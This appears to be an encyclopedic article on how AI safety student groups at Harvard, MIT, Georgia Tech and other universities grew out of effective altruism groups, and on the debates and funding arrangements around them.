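# Effective altruism university groups and the rise of separate AI safety student groups

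## Organisers' reports: how AI safety groups began at Harvard, MIT and other universities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and act on their conclusions. They compare problems such as global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and advanced AI to decide which most deserves their effort, which they call cause prioritisation. At universities, the movement consists largely of EA groups, student societies that introduce these ideas and cover several causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences, also supports many of these groups and advises their organisers.

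New members usually join through an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course in which a small group of students meets with a facilitator once a week for about eight weeks.

EA groups took up AI risk before students founded separate AI safety societies. Many people in EA believe that advanced AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that too few people work on preventing this. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the student groups, began to prioritise AI risk in 2016 and came to treat universities as a recruiting ground, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). In January 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. At least nine university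 groups, most of them EA groups, ran the course in spring 2022.

AI safety groups, which work only on reducing risks from advanced AI, formed around such courses. Most of the record of the first groups comes from the students who ran them. They wrote for other organisers and often used the same posts to recruit staff or mentors. They knew the details best, but they also had reasons to want others to copy their groups.

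### A reading group at Harvard

Alexander Davies, an undergraduate, founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in spring 2022. He later told The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, that his own machine learning research had led him to the argument that increasingly powerful AI might pose serious risks. He wanted to create the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested in the subject.

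For a full semester before Harvard's separate AI safety group began, students there had given away copies of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and had run reading groups and weekly dinners on the subject. The organisers then wrote individually to people they knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. The founders credited the earlier, broader outreach with a large part of their success.

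The group's one rough entry requirement was that a student be considering a career in alignment. It met over dinner on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30 and assigned no homework. Members spent about half of each meeting silently reading the same material, much of it on paper, and then discussed it. This meant that busy students could take part and that everyone had done the reading before the discussion. The topics were technical and included interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Choosing good readings took some expertise, and the organisers doubted that the format would have worked without a few members who already knew the field.

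After three months, HAIST had about 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. This proportion does not measure the group's influence, because HAIST only admitted students who were considering such careers.

Harvard already had outreach on EA and on existential risk, so the founders had to explain why they wanted a separate group. They argued that a group devoted only to AI safety could have a more definite mission and emphasise research in its pitch to students. It could also include people with different motives, such as students who found alignment an absorbing technical puzzle but might not share EA's view of how to do good. HAIST's website and meetings focused on research and gave little space to general talk of catastrophe, partly because the founders thought that working on a frightening problem made for a healthier atmosphere than only talking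 about it. They also saw a risk that some of the students they introduced to the subject might go on to build more powerful AI rather than safer AI.

### The expansion of autumn 2022

Over the next semester the reading group became two organisations, HAIST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), which shared an introductory fellowship. Their organisers described the semester in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* in late 2022. They had extended Ngo's course from seven weekly meetings of an hour and a half to ten of two hours, so that participants could do all the reading during meetings. They advertised it through the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes and through members' friends, and emphasised the problems' technical interest rather than their moral importance.

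More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups averaging ten people. Many of the other applicants were presumably turned down. When the organisers wrote their account, about 60 people were still attending, or 46% of those who had enrolled. A smaller programme on AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that shape AI) kept 14 of its 15 participants. A commenter from Stanford suspected that most of those 15 were already interested in governance when they joined.

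HAIST had more resources than most student societies, including its own office. More than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week, equivalent in total to at least three full-time jobs. All but one of the facilitators had done research on the topic of their group, and most were doctoral students. Two retreats brought together 85 people, including guests from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. The organisers thought the retreats were unusually effective because several participants said afterwards that they were significantly more likely to pursue careers in the field. Statements made so soon after a retreat are weak evidence of what participants will do after they graduate.

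The largest failure was at MIT. With the same syllabus, in the same months, the organisers lost a significantly larger share of participants there than at Harvard. They published no separate figures for the two campuses, but they suggested four causes:

- MAIA had no office and met in scattered classrooms.
- Its programmes started later in the semester.
- Fewer students joined together with friends.
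- MIT students might dislike reading groups as such.

The semester's results don't distinguish between these causes. The contrast is still the closest thing in the early reports to a controlled comparison, and it is evidence against any claim that the method transfers easily between universities, because the method did markedly worse at a second elite university in the same city.

The organisers also admitted that they had put so much effort into beginners that they neglected members who already knew the subject. Many participants liked the recent interpretability research best, but it was covered in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had dropped out. A programme that paired 20 students with research mentors did not start until late October, so most of the students did little research that term.

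In December 2022 Davies and three colleagues announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) to support local students who wanted careers in AI safety. CBAI advertised full-time posts, planned a winter machine learning bootcamp and worked with both student groups. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* now describes CBAI as the group's parent organisation.

### Other routes: Georgia Tech and Wisconsin-Madison

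At Georgia Tech, an EA group formed shortly before the AI safety group. Students started the EA group in August 2021 and ran Ngo's course for 33 participants between February and April 2022. About 30 of the participants had never been involved with the EA group. By the organisers' count, roughly 15 planned to work in AI safety afterwards. The organisers were soon considering a separate club. Gaurav Sett founded the AI Safety Initiative (AISI) in 2022, according to an April 2026 Georgia Tech news article.

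In the 2022–23 school year, the EA group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison set up four separate societies: one for AI safety, one for biosecurity, one for animal advocacy and one, Good Futures, in which students surveyed several existential risks and then took up a research project. The organisers did this mainly because the university allowed each registered society a table at the student organisation fair and one email to every student, so having five societies gave them five tables and five emails. These two channels had historically brought in half of the applications to the EA group's fellowship.

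The new societies stayed close to their parent EA group. Their leaders had all taken the EA fellowship and came to the EA group's leadership meetings, and a central EA team handled their advertising. Yet many members did not know how their society was related to EA, or that it was related at all. Members rarely discussed EA's principles, and hardly anyone made friends across societies. The organisers worried most about what would happen after the founders graduated. A biosecurity group might then turn into an ordinary professional club, and the EA group would have no formal power to prevent it.

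For the AI safety course at Wisconsin, 21 people applied and about 14 finished. Five of them joined the organising team, and an organiser estimated that four had made clear plans to work in the field. Across the four societies, the organisers credited the experiment with leading about nine more students to consider high-impact careers. Nine of the 61 applicants to the new societies (15%) had made clear career plans, compared with 5 of the 57 applicants to the EA fellowship (9%). If three of those nine society applicants had decided otherwise, the two rates would have been nearly equal. Separate registration was not enough to keep Good Futures, a weak programme, going. Thirteen people applied, one finished its research phase, and the organisers shut it down.

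*AI Safety University Organizing*, which summarises the views of organisers from 13 groups, puts the number of AI safety groups at about 70. It reports that many began inside EA groups and became increasingly independent of them.

### The same groups in 2025 and 2026

HAIST is now the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). The name changed between March 2023, when The Harvard Crimson still used the old one, and March 2024, when Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) used the new one. The organisers give no reason for the change in the group's *Our Mission*, and its web address still contains the old initials.

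The group's membership has broadened since 2022, when HAIST aimed at undergraduates heading for technical research. The *Open House Handout* (2025) from the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, describes AISST as a community of technical, law and policy students. The introductory course now lasts eight weeks, with a weekly two-hour meeting over a meal in an office in Harvard Square. More than a hundred people have applied each semester and about half have been accepted, according to the AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*.

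The AI Safety Student Team's *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) reports that members released over 24 technical papers and governance works that summer, many with undergraduates as leaders or major contributors. The members spent the summer in San Francisco, London, Washington and other cities, so other institutions probably deserve part of the credit.

The MIT organisers have fixed most of the problems they reported in 2022. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, members can use MAIA's office day and night, and fellows meet there in sections of about ten, with two facilitators and dinner. Fellows do no work between meetings. MAIA and AISST hold a joint weekend retreat each semester, and MAIA runs machine learning bootcamps with CBAI outside term. In autumn 2026, MIT AI Alignment advertised more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni on its home page. The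 membership figure is not a count of MIT students, because people from outside MIT can join.

*Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026) is a guest's account of one of these retreats, held in March 2026. Undergraduates from other AI safety groups attended, along with graduate students and staff of AI companies, non-profits and government. The guest, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, arrived sceptical of the companies and of talk that the world might end within five years. After three days of argument, the student took more seriously the prospect that AI might soon automate research but still planned to go to graduate school, a smaller change than organisers tend to report.

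Georgia Tech's organisers have published the fullest figures. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv reported that their fellowship received over 160 applications and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students in 2024–25. More than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had come through the fellowship, but fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members. At those cohort sizes, the fellowship produced at most about 25 engaged members that year. Yixiong and Parv planned to focus more on graduate students, who could contribute sooner.

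The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* covers the following year and gives applications, acceptances and attendance for separate technical and policy courses. Their totals over two semesters can be compared with the Harvard and MIT figures.

| Introductory course | Applied | Accepted or enrolled | Share of starters who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 | over 230 | about 130 (57%) | 46% |
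| Georgia Tech, technical, 2025–26 | 238 | about 126 (53%) | about 50% |
| Georgia Tech, policy, 2025–26 | 121 | about 43 (36%) | about 85% |

The technical courses at Harvard and MIT and at Georgia Tech, run three years apart, lost about half their participants. Participants at Harvard and MIT read during the meeting, while those at Georgia Tech had to read beforehand and often did not. Reading in the session is the practice organisers recommend most warmly. They favoured it by nine votes to two in a poll for *AI Safety University Organizing*, and Georgia Tech's organisers are now thinking of moving the reading back into the session. It may well improve learning and discussion, but there is no sign in the attendance figures that it keeps people coming. The comparison is rough, because more than a third of Georgia Tech's technical places were online.

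Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative (AISI) placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and full-time jobs in 2025–26, which its organisers called an outlier year. They reported that only two of the about 40 people who joined self-study groups in technical skills still work with AISI. They expected only two of the six research projects for graduates of the fellowship to lead to anything publishable.

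### Money, staff and self-selection

These accounts show that students can build a large AI safety group within a year and keep it going after the founders leave. It is harder to tell from Harvard and MIT whether a group with an ordinary club's budget could do the same, because three grants totalling about $1.3 million, all paid through CBAI, supported work there. Open Philanthropy recommended $143,751 to rent an office for MAIA, which had lacked one, and $550,000 for education and outreach to Harvard students. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) lists a further $612,470 for MAIA's office and running costs.

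Students outside Boston have also shown interest in AI safety. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a group at the University of British Columbia whose founders hoped to get one to three students excited about the subject. In the group's first academic year, more than 50 people took part in its programmes, and its events drew over 30 people on average. The founders could not tell how much the group had changed anyone's career, but guessed from little evidence that the effect was "significant but not huge".

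Self-selection makes it harder to tell how much any of these groups influenced their members' careers. Georgia Tech's organisers noticed that almost everyone in their group who went on to a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. Some of them would presumably have entered the field without a student group.

The results are even harder to credit to separation from EA. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, whose author helped set up both MAIA and CBAI, reports that MIT's AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applications as its EA programmes. But the separate groups differed from EA groups in subject, pitch and name, and those at Harvard and MIT also had unusual staff and money. None of these organisers ran the same AI course under both an EA name and a separate one. The closest case is Georgia Tech in spring 2022,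 where the EA group still ran the course. About 30 of the 33 participants were new to that group, so the subject brought in outsiders before any separate society existed.

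## Arguments and testimony: should EA groups put AI risk first?

As AI safety groups began to grow, EA group organisers who thought AI was the most serious problem had to choose whether to turn their group towards it, start a second group or carry on as before. They argued about this mainly on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and most of all in 2023. By then ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, and the movement's reputation had been damaged by the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's largest donors.

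The debate often ran three questions together:

- Should an EA group steer its members towards work on AI?
- Should a university have a separate AI safety group?
- Which kind of group should a particular organiser run?

A person can consistently think that a university needs an AI safety group and that the EA group should neither run it nor push its members to join. Most of the people who argued about this ran or advised student groups, or had recently stopped.

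### The case for AI safety groups

In 2023, Kuhan Jeyapragasan made a detailed case for AI safety groups. He had run Stanford's EA group before helping to set up MAIA and CBAI, so he had experience with both kinds of group. He assumed that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good, and asked which kind of group does more to reduce that risk.

His main evidence came from MIT, where AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applications as EA programmes after similar levels of outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions or done significant research took part in the AI safety activities, compared with very few in the EA ones. He thought the gaps at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge were similar but slightly smaller.

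Jeyapragasan also found that graduate students and professors engaged much more with AI safety groups than with EA groups, which he attributed to the AI safety groups' more technical content. But other organisers agreed, in the discussions behind *AI Safety University Organizing*, that graduate students are difficult to attract and that most large groups do too little to reach faculty.

Another argument concerned motives. EA asks people to give equal weight to the interests of strangers, including people not yet born. Jeyapragasan believed this was not the main motive for many, and perhaps most, of the people working full-time on AI risk. An AI safety group could therefore recruit students who did not share EA's ethics, as HAIST's founders had also argued. He expected such students to pick up some of EA's habits anyway, since anyone who wants to reduce the risk has to compare technical research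 with policy work and advocacy. But he admitted that the AI safety groups he knew had put less emphasis on careful reasoning, and that adding it felt slightly unnatural.

He gave some weight to EA's damaged reputation, but he thought the scandals had affected top students' opinion of EA much less than he had feared. He cited a survey in which only 20% of people who had heard of EA had also heard of FTX.

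Jeyapragasan had doubts about his own case. The AI safety groups were too new for anyone to know whether early enthusiasm would lead to careers. Students without strong ethical commitments might drop the subject once they concluded they personally could do little about it. Many of the people he expected to contribute most had come to AI through EA and might never have joined an AI safety group. He wanted more resources to go to AI safety groups at the margin, but he still thought EA groups were worth running.

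### What the MIT ratio supports

A fivefold difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it is good evidence that MIT students wanted an AI safety group. But it measures only interest, so comparing the groups' effects would also require knowing how many of each group's applicants went on to work on AI safety, and how many of them would have done so anyway.

If an AI safety programme attracts five times as many applicants as an EA programme, it leads to more AI safety careers as long as it changes more than a fifth as large a share of its applicants' plans. It may well do so, but this is uncertain because Georgia Tech's organisers noticed self-selection among their own successful members. A student who joins an EA group to work on poverty and leaves to work on AI has changed plans much more than one who joined because of AI.

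The ratio may also be unusually high at MIT, where many students already work with computers. And it doesn't count EA group members who go on to work on global health or animal welfare. Those careers count for little under Jeyapragasan's starting assumption, but many members of EA groups would not accept it. The figure is therefore much stronger evidence for having a separate group at MIT than for closing the EA group or turning it towards AI.

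### Which group should an organiser run?

Jessica McCurdy of CEA wrote a companion piece to Jeyapragasan's. Because he had been fairly positive about AI safety groups, she focused on reasons an organiser might not want to run one. CEA supports EA groups, so she had a professional interest in their survival, but she said she was confused about the choice and that both kinds of group could be very valuable.

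She began with personal fit. An AI safety organiser needs to know the technical subject, or at least enjoy learning it, and many good EA organisers don't. EA groups also produce people who work on AI safety, so an excellent EA group might produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group. An organiser who stayed with the EA group might also find someone better suited to start an AI safety group.

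McCurdy also said that EA groups had lasted for years, whereas the successful AI safety groups were about a year old, had very large resources and unusually talented organisers, and were at top universities. As evidence for the EA groups' influence, she noted that almost everyone at a meeting of EA group organisers had been influenced by such a group. This is weak evidence, because organisers are the people most likely to say so.

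McCurdy's worry about crowding out had a precedent. Students once ran separate groups for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. EA groups displaced almost all of these groups. If AI safety groups did the same to EA groups, students would lose a place to compare problems, and the movement would be less able to change direction if its view of AI proved wrong. McCurdy also thought that careful reasoning came less naturally to AI safety groups, because EA courses teach it explicitly. She granted that many successful movements had formed around one problem.

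Her rough proposal was that the 5 to 15 universities strongest in AI should have well-run AI safety groups and also keep their EA groups. The AI safety groups would work with academics and train students in research, much as HAIST and MAIA were doing. Members of the EA groups would concentrate on cause prioritisation and care less about recruiting large numbers.

*Why EA Community building*, which came from CEA's groups team in the same year, argues that EA groups would become irrelevant or disappear if all the best organisers chose AI safety. It also advises EA groups to be open early on that many people's best guess is AI safety, and to remember that this guess could be wrong. One commenter, unhappy with the reasoning, asked why anyone should fund EA in general if the money for EA groups came mainly from people who wanted more recruits for AI safety.

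Organisers of AI safety groups mostly preferred some distance from EA groups. In a 2024 poll for *AI Safety University Organizing*, nine opposed holding social or working sessions jointly with the EA group, and three and a half were in favour. Some feared that the association with EA would put off students curious about AI, or that EA's reputation would affect their own group's. Others valued the motivation that EA gave people, especially where the two groups shared organisers. They suggested occasional joint events as a compromise.

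### Jobs, time and the risk of speeding up AI

One organiser objected to AI safety communities as early as 2022, when many EA groups were considering a sharp turn towards AI. Anthropic and Redwood Research had recently received about 100 applications for every technical job. The organiser concluded that fewer than 1% of a group's members would ever get jobs in the field, which would make a community hard to sustain. They argued that organisers who cared about AI should leave their groups and become recruiters, looking for people with the right skills and helping them into jobs.

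A commenter from Georgia Tech's EA group replied that the two employers listed hardly any firm requirements, so many unqualified people applied. The commenter added that general AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get, and that AI safety clubs could too. The organiser answered that student clubs spend much of their time on things other than training, and that existing online courses and workshops shared between universities could provide most of the training with less effort. The commenter thought students were more likely to take up something local and in person.

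The 1% figure is the share of applications that succeeded at two employers. It is a poor estimate of the share of members who will find a job, because one person can apply for many posts and to other employers. At a rate of 1%, a group would need about 1,500 members to place 15 in the field. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative placed more than 15 in 2025–26, though its organisers called that an outlier year.

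Competition is still fierce, however. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

Someone who is 18 now may not finish training before the most important decisions about AI have been made, and one contributor to the EA Forum saw this as a reason to favour EA groups over AI safety groups on campus. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025) recommends instead that AI safety groups concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people with little experience have often done some of the best work in AI safety. The same guide says that the most impactful careers to come out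 of these groups have often been the organisers' own. If so, attendance is a particularly poor measure of what a group achieves.

HAIST's founders worried that some of their students might go on to make AI more powerful. Jeyapragasan thought that past writing and recruitment on alignment had perhaps done more to speed up AI than to make it safe. But in 2023 he guessed that commercial interest had become so strong that a few more developers would make little difference. He thought a group could be worth running even if it produced more than ten developers for every safety researcher, and that the real ratio was lower. McCurdy also guessed that market pressure mattered far more than student groups. Neither gave a count of how many former members had gone into each kind of work. Their reasoning may also weaken the case for the groups, because if AI already attracts so many people, students may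 need less help from a club to discover AI safety.

### Testimony from Columbia

In 2023, Dave Banerjee described how Columbia's EA group had steered its members, which made the question of whether EA groups should do this more pressing. He had just resigned as the group's president and left the movement. His account is openly angry and based mostly on his own group.

Banerjee joined the introductory fellowship as a first-year student, and three months later he flew to San Francisco for an EA conference and a retreat. Almost everyone he met at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he came home believing it. He later decided that he had had no chance to check what he heard, because the days were full of conversations, the ideas were new to him, and disagreeing would have made him stand out. Afterwards, people in EA rewarded him socially for his new view and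 never asked him to defend it.

Banerjee then treated others similarly. In the last week of a fellowship he was leading, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in it. He encouraged both to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

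Five people are too few to show how often fellowships change minds, and the participants' answers can't show why they made their choices. Banerjee's account of the unequal follow-up is stronger evidence, because he was reporting his own mistake. It also shows how a group can end up mostly made up of people worried about AI even if its course changes nobody's mind. Participants who find the weeks on existential risk and AI convincing get encouragement and stay, while those who preferred the weeks on global health and animals drift away.

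Banerjee suspected that he overrated facilitators' influence and that the most engaged members had held similar views from the start. Either way, his complaint that students did little real cause prioritisation would still hold. A group that says it compares problems should worry if nearly all its committed members reach the same answer without much comparison.

He did not claim that the answer was wrong. Intensive retreats do not have to promote a cause. One commenter had worked on workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught methods of thinking in a similarly intense setting. Many of the staff were convinced that existential risk was urgent, but the commenter had never heard them discuss how to apply the methods to AI safety.

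### A movement of its own

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, replied to Banerjee that AI safety should have its own movement. He too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs. He thought local groups were especially exposed to it because new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Global health and animal welfare already had movements outside EA, while AI safety had developed largely within it. If AI safety had separate institutions, he argued, EA could go back to asking how to do the most good. He feared that AI safety would otherwise absorb EA, a serious loss if AI progress slowed, the problem stopped being neglected or the case for working on it turned out to be wrong.

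A commenter who had come to AI safety through EA's principles objected that such people belong in EA. The movement had taken AI seriously before most others did, which the commenter regarded as evidence that its principles work, and the commenter's remedy was to teach them better. Another commenter worried that a split would further reduce the variety of opinion, which Banerjee had already complained was lacking, because EA events were among the few places where people with different priorities still talked to each other. *How cause area specific conferences can strengthen the EA* takes a middle position, favouring separate gatherings for each cause without a complete break between AI safety and EA.

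Two years later, much of the separation had happened. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campuses. He proposed that EA also take on neglected problems that advanced AI will raise, such as the welfare of AI systems and the use of AI to seize power. He did not want EA to fade away or retreat to global health and animals. He suggested that at least 30% or so of its teaching might cover causes outside the usual four of global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biosecurity. On this view, an EA group would discuss AI a great deal without becoming a second AI safety group. MacAskill wanted AI safety groups to broaden in the same way.

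### Critics outside the movement

People outside EA have been more concerned with who is recruiting students than with how students divide their clubs. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that wealthy donors were drawing students at elite universities into work on a speculative danger. In the article, Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other AI ethicists argued that the movement distracted people from harms that AI already causes, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered that those harms deserve a strong response, but that others had neglected the larger risks because they seemed speculative.

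The report's main example was Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's AI safety group in 2022. He had cared mostly about animal welfare before he joined the university's EA group, and his shift to AI safety was the kind of change that Banerjee worried about. Mukobi planned to recruit students broadly and move the most promising ones on to more advanced work, but to avoid targeting AI professors who did not share the group's outlook. His email advertising a seminar warned of human extinction but did not mention EA.

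A separate name can spare students an ideology they don't want, but it can also obscure where a group's ideas and money come from. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford course on human extinction, had a related concern about online forums where members reviewed each other's work without academic experts. He came to accept, though, that AI safety deserved some attention, and mentioned that Stanford would soon offer an ordinary computer science course on alignment.

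The wider AI safety field still depends on EA, even with separate student groups. According to Transformer, EA accounts for a small part of the work on global health and animal welfare but dominates AI safety, where a close-knit group of donors funds much of the training. The article warns that people in such a small community can mistake agreement for truth. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

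In 2026 the criticism became more political. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had attacked EA for promoting AI "doom". A month later, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, alleged that EA's supporters had used charities, research organisations and political committees to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Organisers in 2023 had wanted to protect AI safety from EA's reputation, but by 2026 opponents were attacking EA because of its work on AI, so a club that merely drops the EA name is unlikely to escape their criticism.

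### CEA's principles-first position

CEA thinks EA groups should teach the movement's principles and leave members to choose a cause. Its board was open to other directions when it looked for a new chief executive. Zach Robinson, whom it appointed, wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024) that EA "is bigger than any one cause area". He also supported separate work on particular causes, and argued that a community with several causes helps people to question their own priorities. In a 2019 survey of EA members, 42% had changed the cause they ranked highest since joining, but this doesn't show whether they did so after careful comparison or under the kind of pressure Banerjee described.

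Robinson offered his own history as an example. A friend had tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and had failed. Robinson took it seriously only after he had worked on other causes at Open Philanthropy and talked at length with people who shared his values. The MIT students, by contrast, came for AI and ignored EA. Together, these cases suggest that each kind of group reaches some people the other would miss.

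The principles-first position is not neutral between causes. At CEA's main conferences in 2023, 64% of the main-stage content about specific causes covered existential risk, 21% global health and 15% animal welfare. Robinson expected AI safety to keep receiving the most attention. He also saw a danger of circular reasoning, because CEA consults experts who favour work on existential risk and may then invite more people like them to the next consultation. One commenter thought that funders were another source of bias, and that nobody should judge organisers of general EA groups by the causes their members choose.

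CEA's reasoning about student groups depends partly on the success of groups devoted to single causes. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (2024) acknowledges that success and presents EA groups as places where students can test their ideas and change their minds. An EA group that sent nearly everyone to AI safety would add little at a university that already had an AI safety group. In their strategy for 2025–26, Robinson and his chief of staff again ruled out turning CEA into an AI organisation. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), they reported that CEA had revived several EA groups at leading universities, including Stanford's.

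MacAskill supports the principles-first approach but has warned that it can become an excuse for keeping the same old causes. Others doubt that the movement follows it in practice. In 2026 one supporter of the approach objected to CEA's emphasis on growth and feared that EA had become more ideological and less interested in the truth. Another member, who does not work on AI, wrote that people outside that field now gained less from taking part in EA than they had in 2022. The member asked why anyone working on something else should stay if EA had already decided that AI safety was the answer.

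## Funders' announcements: who pays for and advises each kind of group

Student groups need money for food, books and rooms, and some have also received money to pay their organisers. They also need advice, because students graduate and newcomers take over. Before 2022, CEA supplied much of both. Since then, responsibility for funding and mentoring has moved between organisations several times, with the two usually moving at different times.

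| Period | Money for EA groups | Mentoring for EA groups | Money for AI safety groups | Mentoring for AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 and 2023 | Open Philanthropy, with CEA paying some expenses | CEA | Open Philanthropy | CEA, in a pilot from 2023 |
| Late 2024 | Open Philanthropy, with CEA paying some expenses | CEA | Open Philanthropy | Kairos |
| Early 2025 | CEA | CEA | Open Philanthropy | Kairos |
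| Since July 2025 | CEA | CEA | Kairos, for most groups | Kairos |

The money columns list the organisation that chooses which groups to support. Open Philanthropy has funded CEA for many years and also funds Kairos, so both kinds of group still depend on the same donor.

### 2022: CEA sends organisers to Open Philanthropy

Until April 2022, CEA paid and advised organisers at selected leading universities, which it called focus universities. It then closed the programme and referred organisers who wanted pay to two new Open Philanthropy schemes. The University Organizer Fellowship was open to people running groups at any university. The Century Fellowship offered a few people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years.

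CEA said it wanted to narrow its work because its groups team had been trying to support focus universities, new university groups, and city and national groups at once. Demand for basic services at focus universities had more than tripled in a year, which left little time to try anything new. Organisers had asked for more management, but the weekly remote calls that CEA introduced helped less than it had hoped. CEA also thought it had discouraged others from experimenting because it seemed to own the field.

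In January 2022, CEA asked full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the support they got from CEA and from others on a scale of 1 to 7. In the results CEA published, its own activities averaged 4.2 and the others' averaged 5.1. CEA noted that it had divided its own work into 13 items and the others' into eight, which may have lowered its scores, and that it had designed some of its retreats for less involved organisers.

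The survey was also tiny. CEA did not give the number of respondents, but its published total scores of 246 and 201 points imply that about five people on average rated each item. A second survey, of organisers from newer groups, found a smaller gap in the same direction (4.8 to 5.4). The surveys reasonably support CEA's modest conclusion that others were already helping these organisers well. They are of little use in deciding who should fund the organisers, because most of the items were advice and events.

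In August 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement, also stopped taking applications from university groups that Open Philanthropy could fund. Its managers were short of staff and thought that choosing student organisers needed more strategic thought than they could give it. They expected Open Philanthropy to be somewhat stricter, since it was accepting about 68% of applicants, while the fund had accepted just under 85% of university groups. They also saw a drawback in having one team make so many decisions, because its mistakes would affect many groups at once.

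Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel (2022) explained Open Philanthropy's plans for the new fellowship. They wanted to fund more kinds of group than CEA had, and were excited about the Harvard AI Safety Team. Zabel wrote that most people working on the long-term future had come to it through EA, and so had focused on recruiting others the same way. She doubted that people seeing the evidence about AI for the first time would choose that route. She also thought that good pay for organisers would seem more natural in an AI safety group, since people associate AI with a well-paid industry and such a group doesn't claim to be the best use of money.

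The fellowship provided no mentoring or retreats. Bergal and Zabel sent organisers to CEA and others for those.

By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million to fellows at more than a hundred universities and other places. It did not publish how much went to each kind of group. Some large groups also had money from outside the fellowship. Separate grants for AI safety work at Harvard and MIT came to more than a fifth of the fellowship's total. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* lists about $210,000 for a network of students and professionals in Cambridge, England.

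### How CEA came to mentor AI safety groups, and why it stopped

By November 2023, CEA and Open Philanthropy had agreed that Open Philanthropy would be responsible for funding AI safety groups. CEA had made a few grants to such groups before it had a firm policy, but it now told them to apply to Open Philanthropy (CEA, 2023).

But in response to demand, CEA had also begun to mentor AI safety organisers through its Organizer Support Program (OSP), in which an experienced organiser helps a student plan the semester. At the time, the programme lasted three weeks, but most participants kept their mentors for the rest of the semester.

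Although CEA's staff specialised in EA groups, *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) explained that they had started supporting AI safety groups because no single organisation was coordinating the early training of people for AI safety. CEA had hired Agustín Covarrubias to build up this support and then move it out of CEA. He planned to first spend a month with the groups at Harvard, Stanford and MIT to win their backing. He also wanted to write guides for new AI safety organisers, who had far fewer than EA organisers did.

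In spring 2024 CEA advertised for a second co-founder and explained the spin-off. It said that AI safety groups needed more ambitious and specialised support, that they had largely copied EA groups, and that there were early signs that some of those methods did not suit them. Covarrubias had mentioned that they needed technical training and a different way of communicating. CEA added that AI safety groups were not inherently linked to EA, so an independent organisation could reach a wider range of organisers.

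The new organisation, Kairos, started in mid-2024. It took over the mentoring under the name Fieldbuilder Support Program and also took on SPAR, an online programme that pairs people early in their careers with AI safety researchers. In October CEA said it had also spun off the work because it wanted to stay focused on principles-first EA groups. That reason concerns CEA's own identity more than the needs of AI safety students. Both may have mattered, but the announcements do not show which mattered more.

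### The division of December 2024

In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Eli Rose (2024) announced on 10 December that Open Philanthropy would stop taking applications from EA groups at the end of the month. CEA would fund them, as it had before 2022. Open Philanthropy would continue to fund AI safety groups, and its programme would stay open to groups on biosecurity and forecasting.

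Rose's reasons were mostly practical. Open Philanthropy's team now made grants in more areas and wanted others to handle small grants where possible. University groups took a lot of work to fund well, and CEA already knew the organisers through its mentoring and retreats. The move also suited Good Ventures, the foundation that funded much of Open Philanthropy's giving, because it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies. But Rose called that link indirect and said Good Ventures was not withdrawing from EA groups.

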